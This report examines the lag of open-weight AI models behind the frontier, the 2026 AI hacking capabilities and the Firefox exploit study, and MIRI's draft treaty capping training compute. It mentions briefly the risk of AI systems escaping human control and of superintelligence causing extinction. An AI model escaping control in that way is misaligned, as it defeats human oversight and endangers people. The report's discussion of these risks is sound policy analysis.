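In the model, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and each developer's spending stays constant. In practice, the leaders' spending grows quickly and they keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. A performance ceiling shortens the lead. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost nothing left to gain on that task. Publishing an AI model's weights also shortens the lead.

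### Measured delays

If the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of 4.5 a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 18 months to match the leader's current model. A developer with a thousandth of the budget would need more than four and a half years. Measured delays are much shorter. Most of the estimates in the table come from *Open-weight models*, a running list of Epoch AI's findings. The July 2026 estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

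| Published | Models compared with the closed frontier | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | A year or less |
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | Two leading open-weight models, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
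| September 2026 | Open-weight models, on furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Best open-weight model, on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

A hobbyist with a gaming computer can catch up within a year because someone else has paid to train the small model and given it away. Larger open-weight models need better hardware. In *A year to fix security*, the blogger jyn estimates that the hardware to run a fast model from the GLM family, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, costs $5,000 to $15,000.

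Developers of open-weight models also seem to use far less computing for training than the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about the same score on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold and about one eighty-sixth of the figure for Grok 4. Training Grok 4 probably took more computing than necessary, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but even that is about eleven times the figure for Kimi K2.5. The estimates for the two closed models are speculative, but a large error in either would still leave a big difference.

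The four-month estimate from May depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the average delay rises to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress. Six or seven months is probably a better estimate of the general delay than four.

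The true delay could be longer still. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers can't see. This is perhaps because developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for well-known tests. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so a capability can exist for some time before its release, which adds to the delay.

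AISI tests hacking on simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. When a model stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep working through a long task. The July results didn't show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that AISI had seen in two closed models in April.

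### Do capabilities that need heavy inference stay expensive?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that many new AI capabilities will remain costly to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes his argument and replies to it. Ord thinks reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but someone has to pay for the reasoning every time the model is used.

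Ord also thinks that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for more inference. He compared two charts OpenAI published of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times as much inference.

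Epoch AI agrees that heavy inference can be expensive at first but doubts that it stays expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of 3 in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of 5 in a year.

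Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axis of its charts, and better training methods may since have improved the returns. But Epoch AI acknowledges that its own forecast has weaknesses. There may be a minimum size below which a model can't do complicated work, however well its developer trains it. Small models distilled from larger ones also tend to be less reliable than their test scores suggest, so the cost of doing real work may fall more slowly than the cost of passing a test.

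Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord is mostly concerned with the newest models and Epoch AI with the cost of matching older ones. The cost of matching older models matters more for a safeguard against a particular dangerous capability. But publishing a model's weights doesn't remove the cost of inference, which every user has to pay, just as breaking each 40-bit key took a new search.

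Expense limits attacks that need fresh work for every victim much more than attacks that can reuse one result. Tricking a million people with personal messages requires writing a million messages. Developing a program that breaks into a popular browser may require expensive reasoning only once, and its author can then use it against many people.

### Will small models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if their budgets keep growing. Their argument starts from an estimate of how a language model's prediction error falls with training:

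L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where L is the error and C is the amount of training compute in FLOP, adjusted for better algorithms. No amount of training brings the error below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the error above that floor, so the absolute improvement gets smaller every time.

The paper then compares two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every model, while the leader multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year. For both, chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8. With these numbers, the formula gives the following results.

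| Years later | Leader's budget | Meek model's error above the floor | Leader's error above the floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then declines, even though its budget grows millions of times larger. People who only want to run a model catch up faster, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, they can run a model ten times larger for the same money, but training a model that size properly would take about 100 times as much computing.

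The same assumptions are much less reassuring for the meek developer, whose model doesn't reach the leader's year-10 error until year 19. A small difference in error can therefore mean a nine-year delay. Whether the small difference or the long delay matters depends on how closely useful abilities follow the error. If a dangerous ability appears only at the leader's year-10 level, the meek developer would get it nine years after the leader.

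Gundlach and colleagues reach their conclusion by assuming that developers train models to predict a fixed body of text, in which case a larger model mostly learns rarer and narrower skills. But reinforcement learning and training on AI-written data can teach a model things that are not in human text, and they are unsure whether their argument holds for those methods. They also point out that a small reduction in error can reflect an important ability. For example, arithmetic makes up very little of ordinary text, but predicting it well requires learning the rules. In a contest between two models, even a slight advantage may decide which one wins.

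Long tasks can also magnify small differences in reliability. If any mistake makes the whole task fail, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row.

The paper predicts a general convergence, but its evidence was mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best had been catching up with the best models overall on a test of knowledge. In a comparison by model size, a rough substitute for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing. Since then, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight delay has risen from three months to four. There is little sign yet of the general convergence,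 though small models have become very capable.

### Using the delay to prepare

Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the leaders' advantage is greatest a "governance window", in which a few organizations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed the *adaptation buffer*, which is close to Heim and Pilz's critical period. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* defines the buffer as the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do.

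Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that the danger is real and that each of these measures may be useful. But she thinks they can't keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, because it keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She sees a better chance for policies aimed at the frontier, such as limiting how many players can build the largest computing clusters.

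She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Even real nuclear controls have required a treaty, international inspectors and decades of diplomacy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes their partial success to the need for enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

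To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay the open release of new capabilities by months or years and that researchers get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming. Governments and companies would use the time to, for example, help operators of power grids and hospitals improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm from AI capabilities that spread, because controlling their spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

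The buffer may be too short for some of this work. Toner wrote that a capability often took only a couple of years to get from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip, and Epoch AI's estimate is a year or less. New methods could also, without warning, make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Toner doesn't think adaptation would work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have little experience with that problem.

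### Software flaws in 2026

Hacking tests Toner's idea, because the main events are public. In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. The model also wrote an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack, but it worked only in a test environment.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. To create a buffer, Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. These defenders included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations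 to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and released its weights later that month. Fasano and colleagues concluded that it too could build complete exploits on its own. On that basis, the buffer lasted less than five months. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but outside testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

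Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up depends on the measure. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it beat two leading American models on a test of finding known flaws but trailed them on a test of building exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a combined measure and placed it where closed models had been six to seven months earlier, around February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have reached the level of capability that worried Anthropic without matching Mythos Preview.

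The AI model GLM-5.3 was capable enough to be dangerous in at least one realistic setting. Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox security fixes before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to attack all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preparation and early tests, but an attacker with a working setup wouldn't have to pay for all of that again. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, though the researchers spent around $100,000 on those too.

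Defenders had been finding flaws since April, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by May 22. Foxxe Labs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix* reports that one Firefox release alone fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and the company's improved techniques for directing them and filtering out useless results, so access to a strong model was only part of what was needed.

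By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, but only 97 of them, or 6%, had confirmed fixes, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Anthropic said checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. The share fixed has probably risen since, because the count came less than two months into the program. But only about three months after the count, attackers could get an open-weight model that could write exploits.

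The benefit of Mythos Preview itself is disputed. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that it found flaws better than other models did. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also criticized Anthropic for withholding details and found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI's researchers concluded in June that the jump in the model's ability to build exploits was real and large. They were less sure about its ability to find flaws, because defenders had also started spending much more money looking for them.

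Few defenders could use the closed models directly. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* says American companies limited their most capable hacking models to a few hundred approved organizations and couldn't know in advance who would be attacked. It argues that most countries and companies may have to build their defenses on open-weight models for now. Those without access still benefited indirectly, since a fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs it.

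So far there is no clear sign of a wave of attacks on ordinary people. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But the September poll came soon after the release of GLM-5.3, and a poll of individuals can miss attacks on companies and governments.

Defenders can also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. A week may still be too long, because GLM-5.3 developed its fastest successful attack on Firefox in 12 hours.

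## Proposed international limits on AI training

Some researchers want governments to sign an international agreement that bans training AI models above a compute threshold, so that no one can build more dangerous ones. The compute thresholds in European and American law only trigger duties such as testing and reporting. Because these researchers expect any given ability to keep getting cheaper, they would also restrict the research that makes it cheaper. Their proposal is more drastic than faster browser updates, which limit the harm from models that attackers already have.

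One detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles, with notes on each. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

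### What the draft would ban

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it in advance |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The main ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold, somewhat below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues expect models trained below the limit with current algorithms to be safe, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improve.

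Older models have a separate limit because people have already downloaded many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those copies, but they might prevent large modifications. The limit would not protect the models' safeguards, however, because training meant to undo them can use too little computing to reach it. O'Brien and colleagues used only about 10¹⁹ FLOP for the further training they tested against their filtered models.

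Before a run that needs approval, the developer would have to show officials its code and data. Inspectors from both the US and China would be at the site, and either side could refuse approval. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body could pause the run if the model looked dangerous, or make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Renting enough H100s for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.3 million at March 2026 prices. Many companies could afford that, so the agreement can't rely on price to limit training and has to control the chips.

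### Finding and watching the chips

The draft would require owners to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many and partly because smaller clusters are very hard to find.

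Scher and colleagues expect to have clusters of over 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those over 1,000 by day 10, those over 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Large data centers need power lines that satellites can see. Inspectors might also visit aluminum smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody has secretly converted one into a data center. To find smaller clusters, officials would use sales records, interviews with technicians and tips from whistleblowers. Smuggled chips may not appear in any sales record, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken 100,000 to a million H100s into China.

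New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

Inspectors would then have to check what the registered chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text answers but too slow to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods still needed years of development, although physical access to data centers could often substitute for them. Under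 the draft agreement, chips that inspectors couldn't verify would have to be switched off.

A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the inspection would need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members would be the US and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft therefore relies heavily on both countries' intelligence agencies. Violators would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centers.

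### How long 16 chips would take

Scher and colleagues assume that an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s uses 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed. It then performs about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which gives

10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The cluster could reach the approval threshold in a week, but it would take much longer to reach the level at which training is banned. The barrier that registration creates is therefore mostly the time required.

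Better algorithms weaken that barrier. The table shows how much compute an ability would require over time if it took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start and algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year.

| Years later | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s | H100s that would still take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |

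To preserve the two-year wait, governments would have to require registration of single H100s after about two and a half years, and of gaming cards like the RTX 4090 a year later. The RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's speed, although its small memory would make training a large model difficult. If algorithms improved by a factor of 16 a year, the limit would fall to one H100 after a year.

Better chips wouldn't shorten the wait, because the rule measures capacity in H100s. But if the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, the permitted capacity will cost about $150,000 after three years instead of $500,000. More people could then own a cluster just below the limit.

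### Why the draft restricts research

If the computing needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, the registration limit has to fall from 16 chips to one within ln(16)/ln(g) years. That is 2.5 years at g = 3, 6.8 years at g = 1.5 and 29 years at g = 1.1. The agreement could last for decades without inspectors in people's homes only if algorithms improved by no more than about 10% a year.

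The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips, on manufacturing them, and on training across unmonitored sites. Countries would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited parts. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing diseases, could continue.

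To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to track many of them. They concede that a handful of people developing an unusual kind of AI on ordinary computers would be harder to detect.

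None of these measures would work for long on its own. Without chip registration, nobody could check whether a developer had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Registration without monitoring would show where the chips were but not how they were being used, and neither would help much if factories could sell new chips in secret. If research continued, a cluster too small to register would eventually be enough to train the models the limits are meant to prevent. If governments restricted only research, companies could still build more capable models by buying more chips.

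Some progress would probably continue anyway, so the technical body would test models from approved runs to see what a given amount of training could now achieve. If waiting would be dangerous, its director could lower the FLOP limits or the registration limit immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the US and China would both have to agree to keep the change. This process would be much faster than the 180-day wait for changes to the old supercomputer rules. But if the two countries disagreed, the old limit would return while algorithms kept improving.

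### Training spread over many small sites

Registering clusters by size works only if small clusters can't easily train a model together. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

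Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the sites combine their results. They also compress the data the sites exchange. But splitting a run among eight sites has about the same effect as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. By extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need roughly six times as much computing as a single data center.

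Large companies already divide training among data centers, partly because it's hard to get enough power in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Such data centers are easy to find, so a network of small sites is a bigger problem for the agreement.

Several groups have publicly trained models over the internet. The company Prime Intellect trained one of the first large ones, INTELLECT-1. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. The resulting model performed about as well as similar models trained in ordinary data centers, though the comparison wasn't fully controlled. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days at 63% of the efficiency of an H100 data center. The FLOP figures below assume six operations per parameter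 per token, the usual estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 6% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 3% |

Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes an even larger model, with 100 billion parameters. It points out that each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, at about $50 an hour, which few volunteers could afford.

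Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computing as training Covenant-72B. In December 2025, Epoch AI found a gap of about the same size between frontier training runs and the largest runs conducted over the internet, but it reported that the internet runs were growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold. At those rates, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organizers would struggle to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

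That is far below the frontier but 20 times the draft agreement's limit. Covenant-72B was about half the limit, and at 20-fold growth a year, doubling takes less than three months. Public networks are therefore probably close to the limit or past it. A secret network would have more difficulty reaching it because it couldn't advertise for volunteers.

MIRI has already changed the draft because of this problem. The first version measured clusters only by speed. It also banned networks of small clusters, but the owner of one site could deny belonging to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register. In MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubled the cost of a secret frontier-scale network and required five times as many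 sites, any of which a technician might report. The simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments, so the exact numbers are uncertain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that tracking chips and memory makes evasion much more expensive but has to be combined with whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

### How governments could lose the option

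In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, lists 15 developments that would make a later halt harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. A refusal to accept foreign inspectors is reversible, since a government can change its mind. The spread of untracked chips and improvements in distributed training would be difficult to reverse. Better algorithms would be almost impossible to reverse, because people wouldn't forget the methods.

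The number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world's total. Even if American data centers hold most of the world's AI chips, a small remainder could be enough for a dangerous training run. Barnett also worries that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips or keep inspectors out of military data centers.

The most serious change would be if someone created a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build one that could. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, so a developer couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters.

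The draft agreement lets people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. That judgment is now more than a year old, and AI companies are racing to automate their research. An AI system that could do AI research would also undermine restrictions written for human researchers.

Barnett wants governments to locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning chips, and limit the spread of chipmaking equipment. He doesn't ask them to halt AI development now. He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which he takes as a reason to act early. For the same reason, some of these steps may already be too late. But they would be much less burdensome than a halt, and chip tracking would help enforce existing export limits even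 if no halt ever came.

### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here partly because progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make the agreement's limits obsolete with little warning.

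The old US controls on cryptography have been cited as a precedent for restricting technical knowledge. The precedent is discouraging because a court ruled against those controls on First Amendment grounds in 1999. Restrictions on publishing and teaching AI research would probably face the same challenge in the United States.

They reply to the objection that inspections would be too intrusive by noting that nuclear inspectors already use more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. Their draft also requires inspectors to protect commercial and military secrets. They accept that a government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence may be coming.

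According to Ansari, Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it as a general capability would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. The draft avoids much of this problem by focusing on specialized chips made in a few factories. This approach works only while dangerous models need those chips, which is another reason for the research restrictions.

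The economic cost would be large. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose useful AI capabilities, that companies and investors would suffer, and that the US would give up its lead. But they argue that people could keep using existing models, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than societies accept from other technologies. Barnett adds that waiting raises the cost, because people come to depend on AI and invest on the assumption that it will keep improving.

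Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low limit because they think allowing one dangerous model would be much worse than banning many harmless ones. The same reasoning could justify an even lower limit, and their limit may soon be less cautious than they intended. Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched Grok 4, took about six times the permitted computing to train. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, an equally capable model could be trained within the limit by about the autumn of 2027.

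Toner and others would rather prepare society for wide access to dangerous capabilities, since falling costs make those capabilities hard to contain. Scher and colleagues support better defenses but don't think they are enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may favor the attacker permanently. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time, as they were with some Firefox flaws in 2026. Toner herself doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI systems that escape human control, which is MIRI's main concern.

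Toner's point about falling costs is harder to answer. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, a number of FLOP or chips below which training runs are too small to police. If research restrictions only slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the limit on unregistered clusters would still have to fall to a single H100 in less than seven years. Governments would then still need the defenses Toner recommends, and the draft's timetable includes joint work on protecting critical infrastructure during the halt.
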